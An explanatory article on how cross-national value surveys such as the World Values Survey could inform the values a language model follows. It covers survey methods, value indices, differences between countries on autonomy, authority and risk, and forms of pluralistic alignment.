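# Cross-national value surveys as evidence for whose values AI should follow

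## What value surveys measure and what an alignment target is

A value survey is a questionnaire that researchers give to samples of people in many countries to find out what they consider important, right or desirable. The largest programme of this kind is the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan founded in 1981. Social scientists use its data to compare societies and track change over decades. More recently, AI researchers have used the data to compare language models' answers with those of people in different countries, and some train models to bring the two closer together.

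Developers, and anyone who has to judge their work, must decide how far survey answers should shape the values that a model follows. To do so, they have to read what people said in surveys about autonomy, authority and risk, test whether answers from different countries are comparable, and choose whether to count by country, social group or person. They also have to check whether views on child-rearing or government carry over to AI at all and, if they do, decide what such answers could justify. The practical steps that follow are combining conflicting answers, training a model on them and checking the result.

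### From a question to a country score

In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (WVS), run from 2017 to 2022, interviewers showed respondents a card with eleven "qualities that children can be encouraged to learn at home", including independence, obedience, imagination, thrift and religious faith, and had them pick up to five. Interviewers were not allowed to ask for a yes or no to each quality. Someone who thought well of obedience could still leave it out because five other qualities mattered more, so the answers record what respondents prioritize rather than everything they approve of.

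In a blunter question about authority, the interviewer names a possible future change, "greater respect for authority", and the respondent says whether it would be good or bad, or that they don't mind. For moral questions, respondents rate acts such as divorce or abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Interviewers read every question word for word and in order. They may not rephrase or explain it, and they record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it.

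Most interviews take place face to face in people's homes. National teams interview adults aged 18 and over, and according to the Indonesian team of the World Values Survey, the sample has to cover at least 95 per cent of a country's population. Teams choose their samples in different ways. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* reports that Gallup Korea worked from the population of registered residents, left out the island of Jeju (under 1 per cent of the country), divided the rest into eight regions and aimed for 1,200 adults. New Zealand's team surveyed people by post and, according to the Association, expected too many replies from older people and too few from the young. The European Values Study (EVS), the sister programme in Europe, has accepted only probability samples since 2008, as its *EVS Methodology* explains. In a probability sample,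 chance decides who gets an interview. In earlier waves, some teams instead filled quotas, such as a set number of young women and a set number of older men.

No sample matches its country's population exactly. In Indonesia's survey for the eighth wave, 1,370 of the 2,306 respondents were women, about 59 per cent. Analysts can weight the answers to match the known proportions of men and women, so that each woman's answer counts for a little less and each man's for a little more. But the men who were at home and agreed to talk may think differently from the men who were out or refused, and this weighting can't correct for that.

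Researchers often combine several questions into an index. A prominent one is the index of emancipative values, which summarises support for personal autonomy, reproductive choice, gender equality and people's voice in public life. Its author, the political scientist Christian Welzel, in *Online Appendix ⦁ Freedom Rising* (2013), gives the whole recipe. He converts the answers to twelve WVS questions into numbers between 0 and 1, averages them in threes into four parts, and averages the four parts. An invented respondent shows the arithmetic:

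| Part | Questions | Coding | Invented answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Independence, imagination and obedience as qualities for children | 1 for naming independence, 1 for naming imagination, 1 for *not* naming obedience | Names independence only | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67 |
| Equality | Men's prior claim to scarce jobs; university more important for boys; men better as political leaders | From 0 (agrees) to 1 (disagrees), with steps between | Disagrees with all three, none strongly | (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.83 |
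| Choice | Whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable | (Answer − 1) / 9 | 4, 4 and 7 | (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.44 |
| Voice | More say in government, free speech, more say at work and locally, as national goals | 1 if most important, 0.5 if second, otherwise 0 | Free speech second | (0 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.17 |

The respondent's overall score is the average of the four parts, 0.53. Each question carries a twelfth of the total, but the size of a single step differs widely between questions. Naming obedience lowers the score by 0.083, while one step on the abortion scale changes it by 0.009. If someone skips one question in a part, Welzel estimates that part from the other two and gives the person less weight. Welzel assigns 0.75 to "disagree" on two of the equality questions in his text, but 0.66 in his published computer code. Using 0.66 would lower the invented respondent's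 score to 0.51.

None of the twelve questions mentions emancipation. Welzel named the index, chose the questions and decided that valuing obedience should lower the score. This is normal in survey research, but a developer who trains a model towards a high or low score adopts those choices as well as the respondents' answers.

The country score is the average of the respondents' scores, weighted where the sample needs it. For a single item such as independence, it is the percentage who named it. King's College London's *parenting priorities* reports that share as 53 per cent in Great Britain, up from 43 per cent earlier in a series that began in 1990. Two waves used a card with ten qualities instead of eleven, and another left out good manners. Because respondents can pick only five, some of the movement between waves may come from these changes to the card. An average also hides the spread.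 A country score of 0.5 could come from a population that agrees on the middle or from one split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8.

### The main instruments and the state of the eighth wave

The AI literature also draws on several other survey instruments. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people to rate 57 items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). He derived ten basic values from the ratings and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, are compatible, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The European Social Survey (ESS) includes a short version in which respondents judge how much a described person is like them. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used staff surveys at IBM, and GLOBE, a research project on leadership, surveyed managers.

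| Instrument | Who answers | Countries | Years | What it claims to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS and EVS (combined: Integrated Values Survey, IVS) | National samples of adults, 18 and over | 118 countries and territories | Since 1981, in waves | Values and beliefs about family, work, religion, morality and politics |
| ESS | Random national samples, 15 and over | About 40 in Europe and nearby, not all in every round | Since 2002, every two years | Social attitudes, plus Schwartz's values in short form |
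| Schwartz Value Survey | Mostly teachers and students | More than 60 | Since the late 1980s | Ten basic values as guiding principles |
| Hofstede | IBM employees | 40 at first, more later | About 1967–1973 | National culture on four dimensions, later six |
| GLOBE | About 17,000 middle managers | 62 societies | Mid-1990s | Nine dimensions of culture, as it is and as it should be |

A Hofstede score for a country describes how IBM's staff there differed from IBM's staff elsewhere around 1970. Of the surveys in the table, only the WVS, the EVS and the ESS sample whole adult populations, so they are better suited to describing a country's values.

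The World Values Survey's headline coverage makes its data look broader than they are. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, the programme has covered over 120 countries since 1981, with almost 90 per cent of the world's population. No single wave comes near that coverage. The joint file for 2017–2022 holds interviews with more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

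The eighth wave of the WVS began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026. Under an agreement between the WVS and the European Values Study (EVS, 2023), the EVS takes the lead in Europe and the WVS elsewhere, and both use a common core of questions. The joint European surveys run in 2026 and 2027, and the first country started interviewing in December 2025 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*). In April 2026 the World Values Survey website offered data from the first seven waves but not the eighth, and its news list in May included no release of eighth-wave data.

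The last round suggests that the wait can last years. Its European fieldwork started in September 2017, and the European Values Study lists November 2020 as the release date of the first joint EVS/WVS file and June 2024 as that of the latest version. Studies that compare models with many countries at once therefore still rely on the seventh wave, whose interviews nearly all took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

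### What an alignment target is

*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem et al., 2026) defines alignment as ensuring that a model's behaviour is consistent with human values and intentions. This definition doesn't specify which humans, or which of their values. That is the role of an alignment target, the set of values, rules or judgements that developers try to make a model's behaviour follow. It can take the form of written principles, a collection of human ratings or a table of survey percentages.

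Developers cannot avoid having an alignment target. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a ten-year-old who argues with every instruction. The reply will favour firmness, favour giving the child reasons and a say, or set out both approaches. Declining to advise is also a policy, applied to every parent who asks. If nobody at the company has chosen among these responses, the training data and the ratings people gave the model's answers will in effect determine which one parents get.

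In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this method assumes a model should fit the "average" human preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) similarly argues that because organisations' policies differ, training on pooled preferences may build in a consensus that no particular organisation chose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls one likely outcome a "Silicon Valley default".

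All these works discuss the same alternative, pluralistic alignment, which means designing a model to serve people whose values differ instead of assuming one set of values for everybody. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In its invented population, 50 per cent want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent want to keep things as they are.

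With a range target, which the literature calls Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable answers. A single reply would lay out all three positions and the case for each. The difficulty is defining "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Shetty and colleagues require majority agreement. Read literally, that rule would leave the model nothing to present here, since no position has more than half. Surveys can show how much support an answer has, but somebody still has to set the threshold. A low threshold risks false balance, where a fringe view gets the same standing as a well-supported one.

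Under a steerable target, the model should adopt the values of a given user, group or country when asked or configured to do so. If a user tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason from that priority and would probably favour expansion with exemptions. The model meets the target if its answer faithfully reflects the requested values. When those values are a country's, survey answers can be used to check this. Developers must decide which values the model should refuse to adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels invite stereotypes of the people they cover.

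A distributional target concerns many replies at once. Over a large number of samples, half of the model's answers would back broad expansion, 30 per cent expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent no change. Formally, the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x* should equal the share of the reference population *G* that gives it:

*P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>G</sub>(*y* | *x*)

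Survey percentages can be used directly in this equation. But each user sees only one sampled answer, so one person in five would hear that the streets should stay as they are, with no sign that most people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues see this form as mainly useful for simulating a population or testing a questionnaire, where the researcher wants the spread of answers. They also note that a model would express harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

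Wu and Bodhwani argue that to specify a target, a developer must both choose a form and state whose preferences define success. In their hypothetical example, option A is preferred by 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of equal size. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent. They reviewed work up to October 2026 and found 29 studies that specify both a form and a human reference group. Some studies pursue more than one combination of the two, so there are 38 combinations in total. Of these, 17 use a country or region as the reference, 14 use social groups and 7 use a population as a whole.

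## Reading the survey record on autonomy and authority

A developer who takes a country as the reference group for a model needs to know how people there answered, and answers on autonomy and authority vary widely between countries. In Japan, 3 per cent of adults chose obedience as one of the five most important qualities for children to learn at home, compared with 58 per cent in Nigeria. These figures come from King's College London's comparison of 24 countries in the 2017–2022 round of surveys. The table adds answers on strong leaders from *Democracy in theory and practice* (King's College London, 2023) and on divorce, abortion and homosexuality from *A growing liberalisation* (King's College London, 2023).

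| Per cent of adults | Independence | Obedience | Strong leader is good | Divorce justifiable | Abortion justifiable | Homosexuality justifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 31 | 58 | 60 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 32 | 59 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Mexico | 33 | 57 | 70 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| China | 79 | 6 | 41 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| South Korea | 60 | 5 | 67 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 60 | 3 | 27 | 42 | 17 | 44 |
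| United States | 56 | 21 | 38 | 38 | 24 | 44 |
| Sweden | 66 | 7 | 19 | 79 | 74 | 81 |

The "strong leader" column counts people who said that having a leader "who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" is a very good or fairly good way of governing. "Justifiable" means an answer of 8, 9 or 10 on the ten-point scale.

### What people answered

Nigerians tend to value obedience in children and condemn divorce, while Swedes tend to value independence and accept divorce. The other six countries fit neither pattern as well. Chinese respondents named independence more often than Swedes did and hardly ever named obedience, yet only 14 per cent of them called divorce justifiable. In Mexico, where most people want children to learn obedience, acceptance of divorce is twice as high as in China. South Koreans answered much as Swedes did on obedience, but much as Mexicans did on strong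 leaders.

Some of this comes from the question format. Respondents choose up to five qualities, so they can name both independence and obedience, or neither. In Russia 34 per cent picked independence and 19 per cent obedience, which means at least 47 per cent picked neither. Hard work took one of the five places for the 76 per cent of Russians who chose it. A low figure for obedience therefore doesn't show that respondents favour autonomy.

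The cut-off at 8 also matters, because it excludes a respondent who answers 5 on abortion from the "justifiable" column, just as it excludes one who answers 1. South Koreans seem to favour the middle of such scales. When asked how satisfied they were with their political system, 75 per cent gave a middling answer, more than in any of the other 22 countries with data. The figure of 3 per cent for South Koreans who accept abortion may therefore leave out many people with lukewarm views.

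On authority in general, the gap is even wider. In Nigeria, 91 per cent of respondents thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing, according to the counts in *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue. In Japan, 2 per cent thought so and 81 per cent thought it would be bad, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). Most countries lie well inside these extremes. IHSN's figure is 65 per cent for Romania, 53 for Malaysia, 41 for Czechia and 27 for Ukraine, where 18 per cent said they didn't know. These percentages come from raw counts. Weighting could move them by a few points, and the weighted country tables that accompany GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* give the exact shares. Weighting won't close the 89-point gap between Nigeria and Japan, but translation might explain part of it, because a word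 for authority that suggests ministries and police will draw different answers from one that suggests parents and teachers.

People often approve of political systems that look incompatible. In the Philippines, 75 per cent rated a leader unchecked by parliament as good and 74 per cent said the same of a democratic political system, so at least 49 per cent approved of both. In Indonesia, 88 per cent approved of democracy and 64 per cent of army rule, an overlap of at least 52 per cent. Respondents rate each system separately and don't have to choose between them.

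The strong-leader figures therefore measure tolerance more than preference, and British evidence points the same way. In 2022, 24 per cent of UK adults called such a leader a good way of governing. The British Election Study uses a stronger statement, that such a leader would be the best way to run the country. King's College London's *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* (2025) points out that only 13 per cent of Gen Z, the youngest adults, agreed with it in 2024, although they are more open to army rule than older adults are. Still, the World Values Survey is not the only poll to show wide support for a strong leader. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, polled 19 countries, and The Independent reported that favourable views of a strong leader outnumbered unfavourable ones in eight of them, notably India and Tanzania.

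A population can approve of one kind of authority and reject another. In the UK, 61 per cent liked the idea of experts making decisions instead of the government, but only 24 per cent approved of rule by a strong leader and 11 per cent of rule by the army. In Greece, approval was low for all three, at 20 per cent for experts, 9 per cent for a strong leader and 6 per cent for the army. A developer who wants to know how deferential a population is will have to specify which authority they mean.

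Survey answers about divorce, at least, correlate with what people do. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* finds that both acceptance of divorce and divorce itself are more common in nations that emphasise autonomy, and among individuals who value self-direction, stimulation and pleasure. Both are less common in nations that emphasise embeddedness, meaning loyalty to the group and its established order, and among people who value tradition and conformity. Personal values also made more difference in nations that emphasise autonomy.

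### From single answers to a map and an index

Few users of the data work with single questions. The best-known summary is the cultural map by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who reduced ten questions to two scores per country. They used factor analysis, which finds questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the countries where people say God is important are also those where people are proud of their nationality and reject abortion, one score can stand in for all three answers. The two scores accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries on the ten questions.

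The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists its five components: the importance of God in one's life, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and a small index of qualities respondents think children should learn. Choosing obedience and religious faith moves a country's score towards the traditional end, while choosing independence and determination moves it towards the secular-rational end.

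The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. It combines people's answers on whether they put economic and physical security ahead of free speech and a say in decisions, how happy they are, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether they have signed or would sign a petition, and whether most people can be trusted. Sweden is at the self-expression end and Russia is near the survival end. China, Japan and South Korea are high on the secular axis. The United States is low on it for a rich country, because Americans are comparatively religious and proud of their nationality.

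Welzel's later index of emancipative values shares some questions with the map but sorts them differently, into its four parts of autonomy, equality, choice and voice.

| Question | Place on the map | Place in the emancipative values index |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and obedience in children | Traditional / secular-rational | Autonomy |
| Greater respect for authority | Traditional / secular-rational | None |
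| Abortion | Traditional / secular-rational | Choice |
| Homosexuality | Survival / self-expression | Choice |
| Divorce | None | Choice |
| Strong leader | None | None |

So neither summary contains the question on unchecked leaders, and a country's emancipative score says nothing direct about respect for authority.

The autonomy part can be worked out from the published percentages, since it depends only on which qualities people named. In South Korea 60 per cent named independence, 52 per cent named imagination and 95 per cent left out obedience:

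(0.60 + 0.52 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.69

The same calculation gives 0.68 for Sweden, 0.65 for China, 0.55 for the United States and 0.29 for Nigeria. South Korea is level with Sweden on autonomy, and the United States trails both. But on the choice questions, Swedes and South Koreans are about as far apart as any two populations. A model trained towards a higher emancipative score could raise it by recommending independence for children or by defending abortion. Many people in East Asia would welcome the first and object to the second.

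*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, an online appendix to an article by Welzel's critics in the *Journal of Democracy*, lists other questions he could have used. The equality part, which covers only equality between men and women, could have included questions about incomes, or about whether people would object to neighbours of another race or religion. The choice part could have included euthanasia, soft drugs or single motherhood. All of these would reasonably fit under equality or choice, and some would change the order of the countries.

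Inglehart and Welzel both moved towards the view that one dimension describes the differences well enough. That works for a scatter plot, but it loses a lot of what a chatbot would need. For example, King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) reports that 21 per cent of people in the UK think the death penalty justifiable, against 4 per cent in Greece, although the UK is three times as accepting of homosexuality. Values are even less closely linked within countries. *Democracy without Democratic Values* (2006), a reply to Welzel and Inglehart, found that emancipative values don't form a coherent set among individuals. The index of emancipative values has also failed standard statistical tests of whether its scores are comparable between countries.

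### What most countries share

In all 24 countries that King's College London compared, a majority chose good manners as an especially important quality for children, from 52 per cent in the United States to 96 per cent in Egypt. In 21 of them, a majority also chose tolerance and respect for other people. More Egyptians (78 per cent) than Americans (71 per cent) chose tolerance. At least two-thirds of respondents in every country called democracy a good way of governing.

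Schwartz's ten basic values show the same kind of agreement. In 2001, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in most countries rank these values in a similar order. Benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and self-direction (independent thought and action) came near the top, and power over people and resources came near the bottom. The pattern held in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries and among teachers in 56.

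It may seem odd that self-direction ranks high nearly everywhere when countries differ so much on autonomy. But a ranking compares values with one another inside a country, while the gaps above compare one value between countries. Suppose people in country A rate benevolence 6, self-direction 5.5 and power 2, and people in country B rate them 5, 4 and 3. The two countries have the same ranking and still differ by a point and a half on self-direction. (The numbers are invented.)

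Agreement also comes most easily where the wording is most general. In Egypt, 78 per cent want children to be tolerant, but 1 per cent think abortion is justifiable and 17 per cent think divorce is. An Egyptian and a Swede who both want their children to be tolerant could still give a friend opposite advice about leaving a husband. The shared ranking supports giving a model broad principles such as kindness and respect for the user's own thinking, but developers can't use it to decide what the model should say when kindness to a parent conflicts with a person's own judgement.

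### How far countries have moved since 1981

Inglehart and Welzel attribute most of the differences to economic development. In their account, industrial work moves people from the land into organisations run on technical rules, and religious authority weakens. This moves a country up the map, towards secular-rational values. Later, when most people work in services, more of them have education, a secure income and jobs that require their own judgement, and they begin to expect the same freedom elsewhere in life. This moves the country right, towards self-expression values. Consistent with this, secular-rational values correlate with the size of a country's industrial sector (0.65) and self-expression values with the size of its service sector (0.73). They also give weight to religious and cultural history, so two equally rich countries can be in different places on the map.

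Attitudes in Britain have changed much as the theory predicts. The share of people who think homosexuality is justifiable rose from 12 per cent in 1981 to 66 per cent in 2022, and for divorce it rose from 18 to 64 per cent. The share who named obedience as an important quality fell from half in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2022. In the United States, it fell from 39 per cent in 1990 to 21 per cent in 2017.

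In Britain, people changed their minds as adults. Among those born before 1945, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 7 to 44 per cent. A common version of the theory, in which values form in youth and societies change as the young replace the old, doesn't explain this part of the change.

Countries' values have moved further apart. If development moved every country along the same path at a similar pace, their values would have stayed about as far apart as before, or drawn closer as poorer countries caught up. The best evidence comes from 40 value questions that interviewers put to some 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The standard deviation of the countries' average answers, which is larger the more the countries differ, grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. It increased by 141 per cent on homosexuality, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and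 42 per cent on obedience in children. Most of the questions on which countries diverged fastest concern tolerance of how other people live.

Values in Australia and Pakistan have diverged. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality for children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. More generally, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa changed little.

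Part of this fits the theory, since the countries that changed most were mainly rich. But although income per person rose by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada. Hard work became less important as a quality for children in Canada and more important in Hong Kong. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. Wealth seems to affect values differently in different regions.

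Most of the divergence between countries came in the earlier survey rounds. In a fixed group of 33 countries, the change from the 2000s to the 2010s was too small to distinguish from chance.

Over the past 25 years, people in every region have kept a strong preference for democracy but have also become more tolerant of authoritarian leaders, according to King's College London's *Study finds increasing tolerance for a more authoritarian style of political leadership*. In the United States, approval of a leader who doesn't have to bother with Congress and elections rose from 24 per cent in 1995 to 38 per cent in 2017, even as Americans became more permissive about divorce and abortion over roughly the same decades.

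### The dispute over values and democracy

Welzel used the theory to forecast a long-run trend towards democracy. He argued in the *Journal of Democracy* that emancipative values are rising in much of the world and that political systems tend to follow their people's values. If he is right, a developer might feel entitled to train a model towards the values that most countries will eventually reach.

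*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, a paper by his critics, takes 29 countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" in 1995 and compares each country's first and latest emancipative scores. The average went from 0.35 to 0.36. Scores rose by 0.14 in Colombia and 0.09 in Brazil, fell by 0.09 in both Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan, and fell from 0.41 to 0.39 in China. Scores did rise in the countries that were already democracies.

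Welzel's charts show a rise in the first group too, which critics attribute to his method. He estimated values for years without surveys by assuming that the differences between old and young are entirely differences between generations, then added a fixed increase for every passing year. The critics argue that this procedure turns even falling scores into a rising line, as happened for Bangladesh and Pakistan, so no data could ever count against the thesis. This objection is strong, and the British figures are also evidence against the first assumption, since people there changed their views during their lives.

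The critics then tested the forecast that a country with more emancipative values than expected from its institutions will become more democratic, and that one with less emancipative values than expected will become less so. Of the 37 countries predicted to become more democratic after 2013, seven did, 21 did not change and nine became less democratic. Of the 40 predicted to become less democratic, 13 did. Across all 77 countries, the predicted change explained about 1 per cent of the actual change.

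The test covers only seven or eight years, a short period for testing a theory about generations. Freedom House scores were also falling on average at the time, which made predictions of decline more likely to come true. The appendix lists Japan, Pakistan and the Philippines both among the countries predicted to move towards democracy and among those predicted to move away, so the exact counts are doubtful. But the near-zero correlation doesn't depend on a handful of countries.

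This argument dates back to at least 2006, when the reply to Welzel and Inglehart maintained that their evidence disappears with a different measure of democracy, or with a broader measure of modernisation as a control. Neither side has shown that values have no influence on politics. But outside countries that were already free, the surveys offer little support for the claim that the world is converging on emancipative values, so a developer who wants to favour those values will need a moral argument for them rather than a prediction that they will spread.

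### What people mean by democracy

Support for democracy is the most nearly universal answer in the political part of the questionnaire, but people mean different things by democracy. Interviewers also ask people to rate how essential various features are to democracy, from 1 to 10, including that "people obey their rulers". The share who rated this feature 8 or higher was 69 per cent in Indonesia, 64 in Nigeria, 50 in Russia and 42 in China, compared with 26 in the United States, 5 in Germany and 3 in Japan.

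Welzel and Kirsch (2017), in *Democracy Misunderstood*, call such views "authoritarian notions of democracy". To explain why support for democracy is often high in countries that have none, they argue that many people there understand the word in a way that fits their existing government, which lends that government legitimacy. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* summarises the findings of their full analysis, published in 2019. In most autocracies where democracy is popular, people see free elections and civil rights as essential features of democracy, but also army rule or rule by religious leaders. The more common the authoritarian notions are in a country, the more its people overrate how democratic it is, and the less likely it is to hold genuinely competitive elections.

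The newer survey figures fit this pattern. In China, 91 per cent of respondents approve of democracy and 48 per cent say their own country is highly democratic. In the United States, only 28 per cent say their country is highly democratic.

Calling democracy "misunderstood" assumes that political scientists have the authority to define it. A Nigerian who expects citizens to obey an elected government may understand elections perfectly well. The question about obedience is also ambiguous, because "rulers" could mean a strongman or the lawful authorities. In both Sweden and the United States, 26 per cent of people rated obedience essential, compared with 23 per cent in Brazil and Mexico. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Swedes have an authoritarian idea of democracy. Answers to the questions used to measure authoritarian notions also correlate differently from one country to the next,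 so ranking countries by them requires care.

Despite these doubts, a developer would be wrong to read "88 per cent of Indonesians support democracy" as consent to a model that defends parliaments against presidents and generals, because the other answers from the same survey contradict that reading.

### Which disagreements reach an assistant's answers

Many requests to a chatbot, for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, never touch any of this. The disagreements matter when users ask what they should do, or what would be right:

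- A 26-year-old wants to take a job in another city and her parents forbid it. A reply can start from her right to decide or from what she owes her parents, and people in Stockholm and Lagos would probably expect different things. The evidence is indirect, because the obedience question concerns children at home. Few Chinese respondents want obedient children, but that doesn't mean they approve of adults who defy their parents. The seventh wave has two questions that come closer: whether making one's parents proud is a main goal in life, and whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents in old age.
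- A father asks how to handle a ten-year-old who talks back. Here the obedience figures apply directly, and so do those for independence.
- A man asks whether to leave an unhappy marriage. With acceptance of divorce at 5 per cent in Nigeria and 79 per cent in Sweden, the model has to treat separation either as one option among several or as something that needs a special reason.
- A student asks how to tell his family that he is gay, or a woman asks for help in thinking through an abortion. The country score mostly describes the people around the user, who may disagree with them. It is useful for judging what reaction to expect. Whether the model should also adopt the majority's verdict is a separate matter, and a far more contested one.
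- Someone asks whether a president should overrule a deadlocked parliament to get things done. Approval of unchecked leaders runs from 9 per cent in Greece to 75 per cent in the Philippines.
- Someone asks whether their country is a democracy. A model that answers with the scholarly definition will contradict about half the population in China and Indonesia. One that uses the local meaning may end up vouching for the government.

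## Reading the survey record on risk

Somebody has to decide how cautious a chatbot's answers about money, health or safety should be. Surveys of "attitudes to risk" may help, but researchers use that phrase for four different things: willingness to take risks, dislike of uncertainty, the priority given to security, and perceived danger. A shopkeeper might put her savings into a second shop, yet get upset when a supplier changes the delivery rules, prefer more security to more freedom, and never think about traffic accidents. Countries can be just as mixed, and their ranking changes with the measure.

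### Willingness to take risks

The most carefully tested data come from the Global Preference Survey. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold some 90 per cent of the world's population. The polling company Gallup collected the answers in 2012, usually from about 1,000 people per country.

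The survey has two questions on risk. One asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to take risks in general. The other asks them to choose between a sure payment and a draw with an even chance of winning a larger amount or nothing. Interviewers offer this choice five times, raising the sure payment each time the respondent picks the draw and lowering it each time they pick the payment. The five answers narrow down the person's certainty equivalent, which is the sure payment they value as much as the draw.

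Suppose the draw pays 300 euros or nothing, so 150 euros on average. (The amounts are invented.) A person who will settle for a sure 110 euros gives up 40 euros of average winnings to avoid the gamble and is risk averse. A person who holds out for 170 euros enjoys the gamble itself. The risk score combines the two questions with nearly equal weights:

risk score = 0.473 × (draw question) + 0.527 × (self-rating)

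Falk and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the average person in the world sample gets 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

The questions and the weights come from an experiment in which 409 German undergraduates made choices for real money and answered a long list of candidate questions. The researchers kept the questions that best predicted the choices. They adjusted the sums of money to each country's median income and tested the wording in 22 countries, changing "lottery" to "draw" after some Muslim participants objected to the word.

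German students are a narrow basis for a world survey. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (2026), Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The draw question predicted real-money choices about as well in all five countries as it had in Germany, but the self-rating matched its German result only in Colombia. The researchers also found that self-ratings and money choices seem to capture different parts of a person's attitude to risk. Since the self-rating carries more than half the weight in the country scores, small differences between them deserve little trust.

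The regional averages look like this:

| Region | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 |
| North Africa and Middle East | 0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 |
| South America | −0.03 |
| South and East Asia | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 |

The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East, but some of their samples did not cover the whole population. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, Gallup interviewed only Emiratis and Arab expatriates, which left out more than half the adult population.

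Differences between countries account for only 9 per cent of the variation in individual scores. The other 91 per cent is variation among people in the same country, plus measurement error. Even if only a third of the measured variation were genuine, which Falk and colleagues consider a very pessimistic assumption, countries would account for only about 27 per cent of the genuine variation (9 divided by 0.33). Some of the differences within countries are systematic. Women score lower than men in 95 per cent of countries, by about a fifth of a standard deviation overall, and willingness to take risks declines with age.

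Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, compared this survey with other international datasets. They found broadly similar patterns around the world, with some systematic differences between measurement methods. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of their work, says that the combined data cover 116 countries and that richer people are often more willing to take risks than their poorer compatriots, although people in richer countries are often less willing on average. Anyone who guessed a wealthy user's attitude from the average of a wealthy country could therefore underestimate that user's willingness to take risks.

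### Dislike of uncertainty

Respondents know the odds in the draw question, but people usually don't know them outside surveys. A person can be happy to bet on a coin toss but hate starting a job without a clear description. Hofstede, who surveyed IBM staff, called the second attitude uncertainty avoidance, the degree to which people in a culture feel threatened by ambiguous or unstructured situations. Greece has the highest score at 112, while Japan has 92, the United States 46, Sweden 29 and Singapore 8.

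Falk and colleagues list four survey questions used to measure Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance: how often respondents feel nervous or tense, how they would describe their health, whether a good manager needs a precise answer to every question from subordinates, and whether employees should ever break a company's rules in its own interest. None of them mentions danger or gambling. Hofstede insisted that avoiding uncertainty differs from avoiding risk, since people who dislike uncertainty may still take familiar risks such as driving fast.

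Across 62 countries, Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores and the Global Preference Survey's measure of willingness to take risks have a correlation of −0.38. The correlation is negative, as expected, but each measure accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in the other. The mismatches also follow a regional pattern. Countries in Africa and South America appear more willing to take risks in the Global Preference Survey than in Hofstede's data, while large parts of Europe and Asia appear less willing.

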